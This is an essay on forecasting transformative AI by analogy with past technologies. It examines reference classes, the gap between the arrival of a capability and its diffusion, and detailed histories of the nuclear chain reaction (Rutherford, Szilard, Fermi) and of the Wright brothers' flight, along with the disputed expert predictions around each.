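# Reasoning from Vivid Technology Transitions When Forecasting Transformative AI

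## What it means to forecast AI from a past technology

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy defined it this way in 2016, and the term has since become a common target for forecasts. No AI system has yet had an effect that large, so forecasters have no earlier cases to extrapolate from, and many turn to older technologies instead. They cite the atomic bomb and the aeroplane as evidence that change comes sooner than experts expect, or the steam engine and the electric motor as evidence that new technology takes decades to spread.

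The definition sets a very high bar. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that electricity and the internal combustion engine altered much of daily life without matching the industrial revolution's effect on measures of health and wealth. Taken strictly, "comparable" leaves only two past events to compare with, and neither is a single technology. Other forecasters quantify the term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), mentions two common versions, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth and the automation of a substantial share of mental work. The two need not arrive together, since an economy could automate most of its office work and still grow at far less than ten times its old rate if construction and nursing held it back.

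An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, ideally with a probability for each year. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares two. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as the median date for the full automation of remote work, meaning he saw even odds of it happening by then. Part of this gap of nearly twenty years is real disagreement, but the two men also named different levels of AI, and a single date doesn't show how widely each of them spreads his probability across the years.

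The remaining terms are easier to explain with an example unrelated to AI. Suppose a city wants to know whether the tram line it is building will open on time, and an official lists the last twenty tram lines built in similar cities. Those lines are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that their outcomes inform the forecast. If fifteen of the twenty opened late, the base rate of lateness (how often the outcome occurred in the reference class) is 75 percent. An official who forecasts a 75 percent chance of delay from that base rate is taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of this project, such as the contractor's schedule and the soil conditions.

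AI forecasters divide in the same way. Some project the growth of computing power and try to work out what the next systems will be able to do, which is an inside view. Others look up how long earlier technologies took, but they have trouble choosing which technologies to include. Everyone knows what counts as a tram line, but people disagree about whether the atomic bomb belongs on a list with AI. Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies have limited value here because human-level AI has no precedent.

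### Five questions about a past technology

A base rate also needs an outcome to count. Forecasters use past technologies as evidence on at least five separate questions:

- When does the capability arrive? The evidence is the time between the first serious attempts and the first version that worked.
- Do experts see it coming? Here one compares what well-informed people predicted with the date on which the thing worked.
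- Does it arrive in a jump? A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate on some measure, such as explosive power per kilogram.
- How fast does it spread? Economists call the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention diffusion.
- How much does it change the economy? A technology can be everywhere and still leave long-run growth about where it was.

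One case can be strong evidence on one of these and worthless on another. The atomic bomb is useful for judging whether experts see a technology coming, because the physicists' predictions and the outcome are both dated. It is also an obvious candidate for a jump. But it offers almost no evidence about how long diffusion takes, because nobody had to rebuild factories or retrain clerks around the bomb before it mattered. Steam power and electricity are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them and that they keep improving and prompt further inventions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that few people would put nuclear weapons or nuclear power in that group, even though nuclear weapons transformed warfare and relations between states.

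Jason Crawford's account of the steam engine, by contrast, is good evidence about diffusion but can't show whether experts predicted the technology. In Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, recounts that more than fifty years passed between the first practical engine of 1712 and the wide use of engines in factories. He gives no real forecast from before 1712. He only imagines an onlooker who sees the first engine, correctly guesses that engines will power everything, and would have been surprised by how long that took.

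How fast a technology spreads also does not determine how large its effect will be. An IMF (2025) article reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam contributed to productivity only after 1830, and by less than people had believed, because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes how productivity growth rose while households and firms were adopting the light bulb, then fell back once the market was full, leaving output per hour permanently higher. A forecaster could not have told from the light bulb's adoption curve alone whether it would raise growth temporarily or for much longer.

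Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, it is deployed in widely used products, and it begins to have measurable effects on society. Confusing these stages makes compatible forecasts seem to conflict. Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist and economists forecast its effects, so a prediction of human-level AI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

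The RAND review's own use of survey data shows how easy this mistake is to make. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review explains the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording gives some reason to doubt this. An earlier round asked about machines that *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is still a matter of capability. If respondents in 2023 understood the question the same way, most of the 69-year gap comes from phrasing rather than diffusion.

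### Surprise and slowness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, argued in 2017 that key technologies have often seemed decades away until shortly before they arrived, even to the people who went on to build them. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and flew two years later. In *The Precipice*, Ord cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and was running one within four years. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the same example, as Michael Aird notes in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a critical reply to Ord and Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's view, "fifty years" mostly means "I don't see how to do this", and a person can feel that way whether the technology is fifty years away or two. He adds that the arrival date depends on what the best-informed team knows, while most forecasters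 have only average knowledge of the field and judge the difficulty by the tools of their own day. He concluded that a confident "not for decades" is very weak evidence that a technology is far off, but not that AI must be near, since people also said "decades" when flight really was decades away.

Crawford argues from steam engines and electric motors that great technologies take decades or even centuries to displace what came before. Early versions lack power and reliability and suit only a few uses, and the full benefit comes after people redesign whole systems around the new machine. A factory with a motor on every machine needs a different floor plan from one with a central shaft. He guesses that the AI transition will take decades too, though he grants that such transitions have become faster each time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached much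 the same view in 2025 from a general account of how technology affects society. They argue that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, and that before then products must be built, users must learn, and organisations and laws must slowly change, each of which can happen only so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the thesis, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

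These arguments answer different questions. Let *A* be the year in which the capability first exists, and *L* the number of years from then until its effect matches that of the industrial revolution. Transformative AI, by its definition, arrives in year *A* + *L*. Yudkowsky's argument is about *A*, and more exactly about how little experts' statements reveal of it. Crawford's is about *L*. Take some invented numbers: a forecaster thinks the capability equally likely to arrive in 2030 or in 2045, and the lag equally likely to be five years or thirty, whichever arrival date turns out to be right. The possible dates for transformative AI are then 2035, 2050, 2060 and 2075, at 25 percent each. This forecaster is certain of the capability by 2045 and gives transformative AI only one chance in four by the same year. A reader who hears just one of those two figures will take the forecaster for an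 enthusiast or a sceptic, depending on which one it is. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists this among fourteen common mistakes, as forecasting very different things while using the same words. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks.)

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should win or lose them supporters, though some of their supporters miss this. Interest in their thesis surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, a model that disappointed many people in 2025, and they called the surge strange in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

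The two arguments do conflict if *L* depends on *A*. In the example above, the lag was the same whatever the arrival date, and nothing about the arriving system could shorten it. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable AI would speed up its own deployment, and they add that software reaches users through the cloud almost at once. They also note that a dangerous capability can have consequences before anybody deploys it widely, as the bomb did. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, in institutions and the physical world, and that better technical design cannot remove them. Past technologies offer limited evidence on this question. A steam engine could not plan its own installation, so the historical lags all come from cases in which people did all the adapting.

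### How much of the dispute is about history

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, much more than about the technology itself. They describe two camps. Transformationalists expect AGI to arrive and remake society. Sceptics, a looser group, doubt that AI can or will meet that expectation. According to Fisher and Severini, the camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how anyone would recognise it, over what timescale one can sensibly make technological predictions, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. They think science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions.

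The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, has long disagreed with Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of his data. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the record of human progress, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. More of the same data is unlikely to reconcile them, since they already share so much of it. In its review, RAND similarly observes that AI forecasters often reach very different conclusions about timelines while working in the same organisations and looking at the same evidence.

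But a reading of history can be tested and turn out to be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. In the United States, adoption is now about 92 percent, according to Fisher and Severini. Modis had offered the number as a rough notion, and one bad fit does not refute S-curves in general, but it is a reason to be less confident when applying them to a young technology.

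Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the past. The main one in Sarma and colleagues' review is whether more computing power and data will carry present AI designs all the way to AGI. One side points to scaling laws, measured regularities in how performance improves as those inputs grow, which have held over several orders of magnitude. Opponents answer that present systems lack capacities, such as causal reasoning, that no amount of scaling will supply. Evidence on this question comes from training and testing larger models, not from the history of the dynamo. That history also doesn't help with forecasts that start from the computing power of the human brain, where estimates differ by orders of magnitude and a modest change can move the predicted date by decades. Fisher and Severini grant that many scientific debates about AI, including those over resources and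 the limits of scaling, are highly technical. They interpreted published arguments and did not count who disagrees about what, so their thesis identifies a kind of disagreement but does not show what share of all disagreements it accounts for.

That share is probably larger for diffusion than for arrival, and some disputes involve both. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is usually contrasted with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to where progress happens. In the scenario, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a research laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor think each advance needs feedback from real use. Whether a laboratory can do without that feedback is a technical question that AI companies can answer by trying. But most of the evidence anyone has about how long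 hospitals and courts take to change once the systems exist comes from the past.

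## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1945

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". In the popular version of the story, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper the next morning, took offence, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) describes Szilard taking the remark as a personal challenge. Nine years later Enrico Fermi produced a chain reaction in Chicago, and in 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Ord and Yudkowsky use the story to show that a leading expert can dismiss a technology that is about to arrive.

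Szilard's idea relied on the neutron, which James Chadwick had identified in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could strike two more nuclei and free four neutrons, and so on. About eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

Rutherford was talking about a process with no such multiplication. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. Even at 20,000 electron volts per proton, they would have put in more than 100,000 times the energy they got out. Europhysics News (2011) concludes that Rutherford's remark was certainly true of a single reaction, and that a different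 result requires a chain reaction.

### What Rutherford said and what he believed

Most retellings shorten Rutherford's sentence. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission, quotes a longer version from the New York Times. In it, he said that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. Those qualifications limit his claim to what was possible in 1933, and it was correct.

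Other reports omit these limits. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reproduces the London Times's version, in which Rutherford called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and applied "moonshine" to anyone who looked to atoms for power. Today in Science History gives a similar wording. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, had him saying that experiments had already proved such hopes to be moonshine. The strongest version is in A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of Rutherford, in which Rutherford adds that people are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. That is a forecast, and it was wrong, so the defence that he was only describing present means depends on which report one trusts.

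The historian of science John G. Jenkin offers a different defence. In a passage quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, he says he thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release nuclear energy and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible weapon. Some of the record fits this. In 1916 Rutherford said in public that he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people could live in peace, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* attributes the same concern to him. Around 1930 he suggested to Maurice Hankey, secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence.

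But in a private letter of 1922 Rutherford told an old friend not to be alarmed, because if such a thing were feasible it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. "I sleep quite soundly at nights," he added. And in January 1936 he told a lecture audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. Someone trying to hide the neutron route would be unlikely to announce it in a lecture. Jenkin may still be right about 1933, in which case the moonshine remark was never a forecast and the case is about whether experts say what they think.

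### Szilard's patent

Nobody knows exactly when Szilard had his idea. Ord dates it in his main text to the morning after the speech, but expresses some doubt in a footnote. Szilard remembered a walk in the autumn of 1933 and could not say whether the British Association had met in August, September or October. According to Badash and colleagues, he first went to Cambridge to propose a different chain to Rutherford, in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything and was vexed. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," Szilard told his friend Edward Teller. In this account he turned to neutrons only afterwards. However, in a letter of May 1936 Szilard mentioned a short interview with Rutherford about two years earlier, at which he had brought up his patents.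 If that was the same meeting, he had already thought of using neutrons by then. The earliest firm date is March 1934, when he applied for a patent.

Szilard's secret British patent, *Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements*, came from applications he filed between 1934 and 1935. In it he proposed a chain reaction in which a carbon nucleus absorbs a double neutron (two neutrons bound together) and releases a single one. A beryllium nucleus then absorbs the single neutron and releases a double one, which another carbon nucleus absorbs. Each round would yield about 3.3 million electron volts, roughly a sixtieth of what a uranium nucleus releases when it splits.

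Most of this could not have worked. No experiment had found a double neutron, and two neutrons do not stay bound together. The chain also would not have grown, because each round began and ended with one particle. Szilard did suggest a growing version, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two ordinary ones, but that reaction consumes about 1.7 million electron volts of energy instead of releasing any. He also described a reactor with a heat exchanger and a turbine that relied on a fuel he had not found. A physicist who read this in 1934 had good reason to put it aside, since the scheme needed an unknown particle or element and, as written, offered a modest source of heat at best.

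Szilard's own experiments supported the same conclusion. In the summer of 1934 he and T. A. Chalmers found, at a London hospital, that gamma rays from radium knock neutrons out of beryllium. Further work showed that this took about 1.6 million electron volts, which was hard to reconcile with his belief that the beryllium nucleus was close to breaking apart. Indium, another candidate for a chain reaction, also failed. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent to keep it secret, and asked to withdraw it. A month later, after reading about fission, he cabled the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

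Historians of the period disagree about how much credit Szilard deserves. His defenders argue that the idea of multiple neutrons was respectable because Rutherford had suggested it in 1920. They also blame his mistake about beryllium on the published atomic masses he used, in which an error in the figure for helium made the reaction appear to release energy. His patent application of March 1934 included chains of ordinary neutrons and named uranium and thorium as candidates. He worked out that such a material would have a critical thickness, above which he could "produce an explosion".

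These points show that Szilard was not a crank, but they are weaker evidence that others should have believed him. He picked uranium because it emits alpha particles, which is not evidence of whether a neutron will split it. Readers now notice that passage because they know how things turned out.

The defenders' best argument is that the physicists who turned Szilard down had not read his patent applications and were rejecting atomic energy in general. Henry Tizard, later the British government's chief scientific adviser, reportedly asked whether anyone really thought the universe was made in this way. The faults in the patent don't justify that confidence. An inexpensive test was also available. Szilard wanted to test all 92 known elements one by one and asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann to find £2,000 for it, but Weizmann could not raise the money. In Rome, Fermi's group was already splitting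 uranium with neutrons but mistook the fragments for new heavy elements.

### Four decades of opinion

Rutherford was one voice among many. Badash and colleagues collected what scientists said about atomic energy from the discovery of radioactivity until 1939, in speeches, articles, letters and newspaper interviews. Some of the clearest statements are these:

| Year | Who | View |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Frederick Soddy, chemist | The Earth is a store of explosives that may only need a detonator |
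| 1914 | Ernest Rutherford | Controlling the rate of radioactive decay does not look promising |
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | Certain to come, perhaps soon, perhaps after a century |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | Will come, but after people have travelled to the Moon |
| 1928 | Robert Millikan, physicist | Nearly all matter is already in its most stable state |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, physicist | Researchers will learn to set off explosive chain reactions |
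| 1935 | Arthur Eddington, astrophysicist | Practical use is no more than an idle dream |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | The goal recedes as knowledge advances |

This sample is not random, because the historians looked for people who had spoken on the subject, and most scientists had not. It is still far broader than a single quotation, and it does not show a profession united in denial. A careful observer in 1933 would have reported that experts disagreed. After the moonshine speech, the Associated Press asked several American scientists for their views. Three, including the physicist Isidor Rabi, agreed with Rutherford. A fourth refused to believe that the discovery of new principles was over. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of success but called it "purely a matter of marksmanship".

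Hardly any of them gave dates. Vernadsky's range was so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong. Haldane got the order wrong, since the first reactor ran in 1942 and people first reached the Moon in 1969.

The optimists correctly predicted that nuclear energy would be released, but not how. Badash and colleagues explain that every hopeful forecast assumed somebody would make a known process more efficient, by hitting more nuclei or speeding up natural decay, and nobody expected a new phenomenon. In forty years of experiments, physicists had seen nuclei emit nothing larger than an alpha particle, and they were not prepared to believe that a nucleus could break in two. Measurements of nuclear masses were good enough to show that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy, yet nobody seems to have discussed it. Chain reactions were familiar from chemistry, but Rutherford had argued that nuclei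 lie too far apart for one to disturb its neighbours, and that made sense to his colleagues. Apart from Szilard, the historians found only one person who had conceived of a neutron chain, the Soviet theorist Lev Landau. He remarked in 1934 that if someone found a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them, "one is all set".

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. They called their conclusion a drastic step against all previous experience in nuclear physics. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. When Frisch told Niels Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said that they had all been fools. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer offered a proof that fission was impossible, then saw the evidence a few hours later. Within minutes he suggested that fission should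 also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

### Fermi's ten percent

Fission made a chain reaction conceivable, but it would work only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons. At the end of January 1939, nobody had measured how many were released. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject so that Germany would learn nothing. He asked Rabi to persuade Fermi, who was also there, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard pressed him, he conceded that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote when it may kill you.

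Ord quotes Fermi's phrase "remote possibility" in his main text and gives the figure of ten percent in a footnote. The figure matters because a forecaster who says ten percent has not said that something will not happen. A well-calibrated forecaster's stated confidence matches results, so about one in ten of the events he rates at ten percent should occur. One event cannot establish whether Fermi was well calibrated, though it carries some information. Suppose that if he was too sceptical, things he rated at ten percent happened half the time. The success of the chain reaction is then five times as probable if he was too sceptical as if he was well calibrated, which is a likelihood ratio of five. Someone who began by giving 20 percent to the idea that Fermi was too sceptical would end at about 56 percent.

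That calculation holds only if the forecast was chosen without regard to how it turned out. People retell this one because the chain reaction worked, so it is very weak evidence about the forecaster. Most memorable cases have the same problem.

Fermi also gave up his ten percent estimate after little more than a month. By early March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen neutrons coming out of uranium, and Fermi had results of his own. That spring teams in Paris and New York estimated between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission, and the true figure is about 2.5. Fermi agreed for a time to delay publication. The anecdote's striking contrast between a dismissal in 1939 and a working reactor in 1942 leaves out this revision.

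Michael Aird, in his 2020 reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, suggested on these grounds that the case might be a failure of communication, with little or no failure of forecasting. One reader said that learning Fermi meant ten percent changed how the incident looked. Another answered that it made little practical difference, because an accurate forecast that leaves listeners with a false impression is about as harmful as a wrong one. If experts say "remote" whenever they privately mean ten percent, outsiders still cannot learn from them whether a technology is near. Aird replied that people can ask for a number, as Rabi did. That works when the expert is willing to give one, but it does not help anyone who hears only the public statement.

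The same reader pointed out that less than four years before Fermi produced a chain reaction, he thought one probably would not work, even though he was perhaps the best-informed person in the world on neutrons. However well calibrated he was, he lacked most of the information that would have settled the question. This is the stronger use of the case, and it does not require claiming that Fermi reasoned badly.

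Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the exchange, including the ten percent figure, in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online material for their 2025 book on the dangers of AI. They do not think a remote possibility deserves attention just because it might be fatal, but they say that ten percent was never remote. They conclude that a person can sometimes see that a drastic technology is possible before others do, and that even a great expert's first intuitions are a poor guide. They ask what physical argument could have led Fermi to say "Nuts!", and suspect that the idea simply felt crazy to him.

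Yudkowsky and Soares go straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's reply and call Hitler Germany's "new chancellor", as though Fermi had rejected the original scheme. The conversation took place in early 1939, when Hitler had been in power for six years, and it concerned the newly discovered fission of uranium. Frisch also had a physical argument for doubt at that point, reasoning that uranium ore would not exist if uranium could sustain a chain reaction. He was right about ore in the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to an argument of this kind that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not, as Fermi later did with graphite blocks and very pure uranium. They add that people can always find plausible arguments against things that are true. They can, but they can also find them against things that are false, and in February 1939 nobody could yet tell whether a chain reaction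 in uranium was possible.

### A bomb for the next generation

Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate scientist or layman in 1939 could have known that nuclear weapons were conceivable. Science News Letter mentioned explosives in February. In April, reporters covered a meeting of the American Physical Society where Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that slow neutrons split, could destroy everything for miles around a laboratory. In Germany, a ministry held a conference on uranium on 29 April, a week after the Paris team published its estimate of the neutrons released per fission, and by the summer the German army had an office for nuclear research.

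Few physicists expected to see a nuclear weapon soon. The historians sum up the attitude as a belief that if anybody made one, it would be the next generation, and they give several reasons for it. Physicists doubted that anyone could separate enough uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, or bring the pieces together fast enough. Many thought they were doing basic research, and their training had not taught them to forecast its uses. The historians think scientists have no more foresight than other people about matters outside their own work. War also seemed a bad time to begin a long project.

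That April, Bohr told colleagues at Princeton, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," and he therefore thought it would not happen. He was nearly right about the effort, as the American project cost two billion dollars and separated uranium in factories. His forecast was wrong because he did not expect a government to pay for such a project. In the late 1930s neither the US Army nor the US Navy spent more than seven million dollars a year on research, and Szilard was looking for private donors to fund his experiments.

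The technical estimate also changed. British uranium research was close to being abandoned in the spring of 1940, when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium-235, rather than the tons others had assumed. Their result revived both the British work and a faltering American effort. The bombing of Hiroshima came a little over five years after that calculation and about six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

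The historians explain persuasively why physicists left the bomb to others, since much of their evidence comes from notebooks and letters from 1939. Their account is weaker on how many physicists held each view, because it focuses on the United States and on people who left records. They also warn that recollections gathered decades later are less reliable than documents of the time.

### Aird's doubts about the case

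Aird's main objection to the Rutherford story is that Szilard thought of the chain reaction because Rutherford's speech annoyed him. The timing was therefore no coincidence, and the forecasting error looks less astonishing than "the very next morning" suggests. One commenter thought this supported Ord and Yudkowsky, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would set off the discovery, which makes technology look even harder to predict. The commenter added that if confident denials regularly backfired, expert forecasts would be worse than useless. Aird accepted part of this, but doubted that such effects are common enough to outweigh ordinary errors.

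Both sides give Rutherford's speech too much credit. Szilard's idea was useless without fission, which Hahn and Strassmann found while studying what they took to be radium in bombarded uranium. Their work owed nothing to Szilard or to Rutherford's remark, so the speech did not make the bomb possible. At most, it led Szilard to understand the news of fission unusually fast in January 1939 and push others to act, which may have resulted in an earlier bomb.

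Aird also doubts how far the bomb resembles AI, because governments developed it in wartime secrecy while AI companies, in 2020, published much of their work. Yudkowsky had argued, correctly, that most people had no warning before Hiroshima, but secrecy explains much of that, and Aird notes that insiders in Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union knew such weapons might be coming. One commenter replied that AI research had already begun to close and might be closed by the time the largest advances came, leaving only insiders with warning. How well the comparison holds on this point therefore depends on how open AI companies are.

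Another objection applies to Aird's whole approach. Anyone who looks hard enough can find a reason not to count a failed forecast: the speaker was hiding something, or meant ten percent, or was talking about present means. Ordinary expert predictions of the twentieth century probably have just as many flaws, and so may those that experts make today. This is a fair warning, but the details about Rutherford and Fermi, besides excusing them, change what the case is evidence for.

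The nuclear case is good evidence that experts can be surprised by a discovery nobody in the field is looking for. Until December 1938, the date of atomic energy depended on a fact about uranium that no one knew, so even a careful forecaster could not have made a good forecast. Optimistic forecasts were no better grounded than pessimistic ones. After the discovery, physicists understood the possibilities within days, disagreed for about a year about whether a weapon was practical, and mostly underestimated how much money and labour a government at war would spend.

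The case leaves open whether today's AI researchers are in the position of physicists in 1933 or in 1940. If more computing power and data are enough to take present designs to transformative AI, the closer parallel is 1940, when physicists knew the process and the date depended mainly on effort. If some essential idea is missing, the closer parallel is 1933, and an expert's confident forecast deserves little weight, whether it is "not for decades" or "soon". Soddy was warning about the explosive power in atoms in 1903, and anyone who had started preparing then would have waited more than forty years.

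## Powered flight, 1901 to 1969

The aeroplane looks like a cleaner case than the bomb, because its inventors did not have to wait for anyone to discover a new phenomenon, and one of them was the expert who misjudged the date. In 1901, as Ord and Yudkowsky both tell it, Wilbur Wright said that flight was fifty years away. On 17 December 1903 he and his brother Orville, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds. By October 1905, according to American Heritage, they had a practical aeroplane that could bank, circle and stay up for half an hour.

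### The fifty-year remark

Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, a collection that gives a date and an occasion for most of its entries, traces the 50-year figure to a speech Wilbur Wright gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. He confessed that he had told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years", and said the shock of being so wrong had made him avoid making predictions ever since.

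In another account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur recalled predicting that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered the line as "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!" The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission prints both versions, and Time gives the thousand years as a plain prediction made in 1901. Wilbur was 34 that summer and Orville was about to turn 30, so not "within our lifetime" means something like fifty years, and Wilbur's two accounts roughly agree. The thousand years is probably an exaggeration, either Wilbur's at the time or Orville's afterwards.

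Aird, in his reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, offers three explanations for Wilbur's remark other than a sincere forecast that failed. Wilbur may have made the story up to make the achievement sound more remarkable, he may have misremembered a vaguer remark, or he may have said the words out of frustration without meaning them as a forecast. Aird adds that even if Wilbur did mean them, this was one private remark in years of work, and it reveals little about the forecasts that experts publish. A commenter objected that all this was speculation and that nothing contradicted the usual reading.

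The documents provide only a little evidence, but they make outright invention unlikely, since both brothers remembered a gloomy remark and Wilbur himself called it a prediction. Frustration is a better explanation. On 22 August 1901, the day he got home from that year's glider trials, Wilbur wrote to Octave Chanute, a railway engineer who had become the brothers' mentor. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901) reports that the last week had brought no great results and that the glider had behaved in a way that "completely upsets our theories" of turning. Wilbur doubted that they would go back in October, but he did not mention fifty years.

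Wilbur was gloomy because the glider had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted, so the data everyone relied on seemed to be wrong. The brothers built a small wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan, and by Christmas they had tested more than two hundred wing shapes. Their 1902 glider was about twice as efficient as any before it, and that December Wilbur wrote that they would fit a motor if the next machine went well. If he ever believed that flight was fifty years away, he did so for a few months at most, much as Fermi kept his ten percent estimate for a few weeks.

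Wright kept making predictions afterwards. On New Year's Day 1908, ten months before the Paris speech, Wright (1908) told Chanute that he still expected others to need at least five years to solve the flying problem independently. French enthusiasts had said two years earlier that they would surpass the Wrights within three months, and he enjoyed pointing out that they had not. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre in France. Whether that refutes Wright's forecast depends on what counts as "independent", because Chanute had described the brothers' gliders to a French audience in 1903. Only the worst of Wright's forecasts became famous, although he also predicted later that January that governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within fifteen years, which they did during the First World War.

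### The verdicts of impossibility

Ord also refers to the many eminent scientists who thought heavier-than-air flight impossible, without naming any. Aird looked up the first and last quotations on a list that Yudkowsky cites and could substantiate only the first. He suspected that a large portion of such lists might be apocryphal. The best-known quotations are better documented, though several are narrower denials than the lists suggest.

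Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* attributes the sentence "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible" to Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of his day, and dates it to 1895 without giving a source. Great Aviation Quotes has a traceable statement, a letter of December 1896 in which Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society. He wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", but gave no argument for this view.

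Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, argued in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901, weeks after Wilbur's low point, that carrying even one man from place to place at will required "the discovery of some new metal or some new force". The Wrights needed neither, though they did cast their engine's body in aluminium, a metal engineers already knew. In the sentence that most lists quote, from a book published in 1906, Newcomb considered it proved, as completely as any physical fact could be, that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces would let people "fly long distances through the air". Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, which marked a cross-country flight of 1911, quoted this and said that Newcomb had branded the flying machine an absurdity. He had made the narrower claim that long flights were impossible by known means, but Harry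 Atwood refuted that too, in an aeroplane made of wood and cloth with a petrol engine.

Newcomb's most careful article appeared on 22 October 1903. In it he said only that the pilot's weight "may well prove an insurmountable obstacle", and asked how anyone would land a machine that falls as soon as it slows down. The question was fair, but glider pilots had already solved the problem. The Wrights had made more than a thousand glides in the autumn of 1902, and they landed by touching down while still moving.

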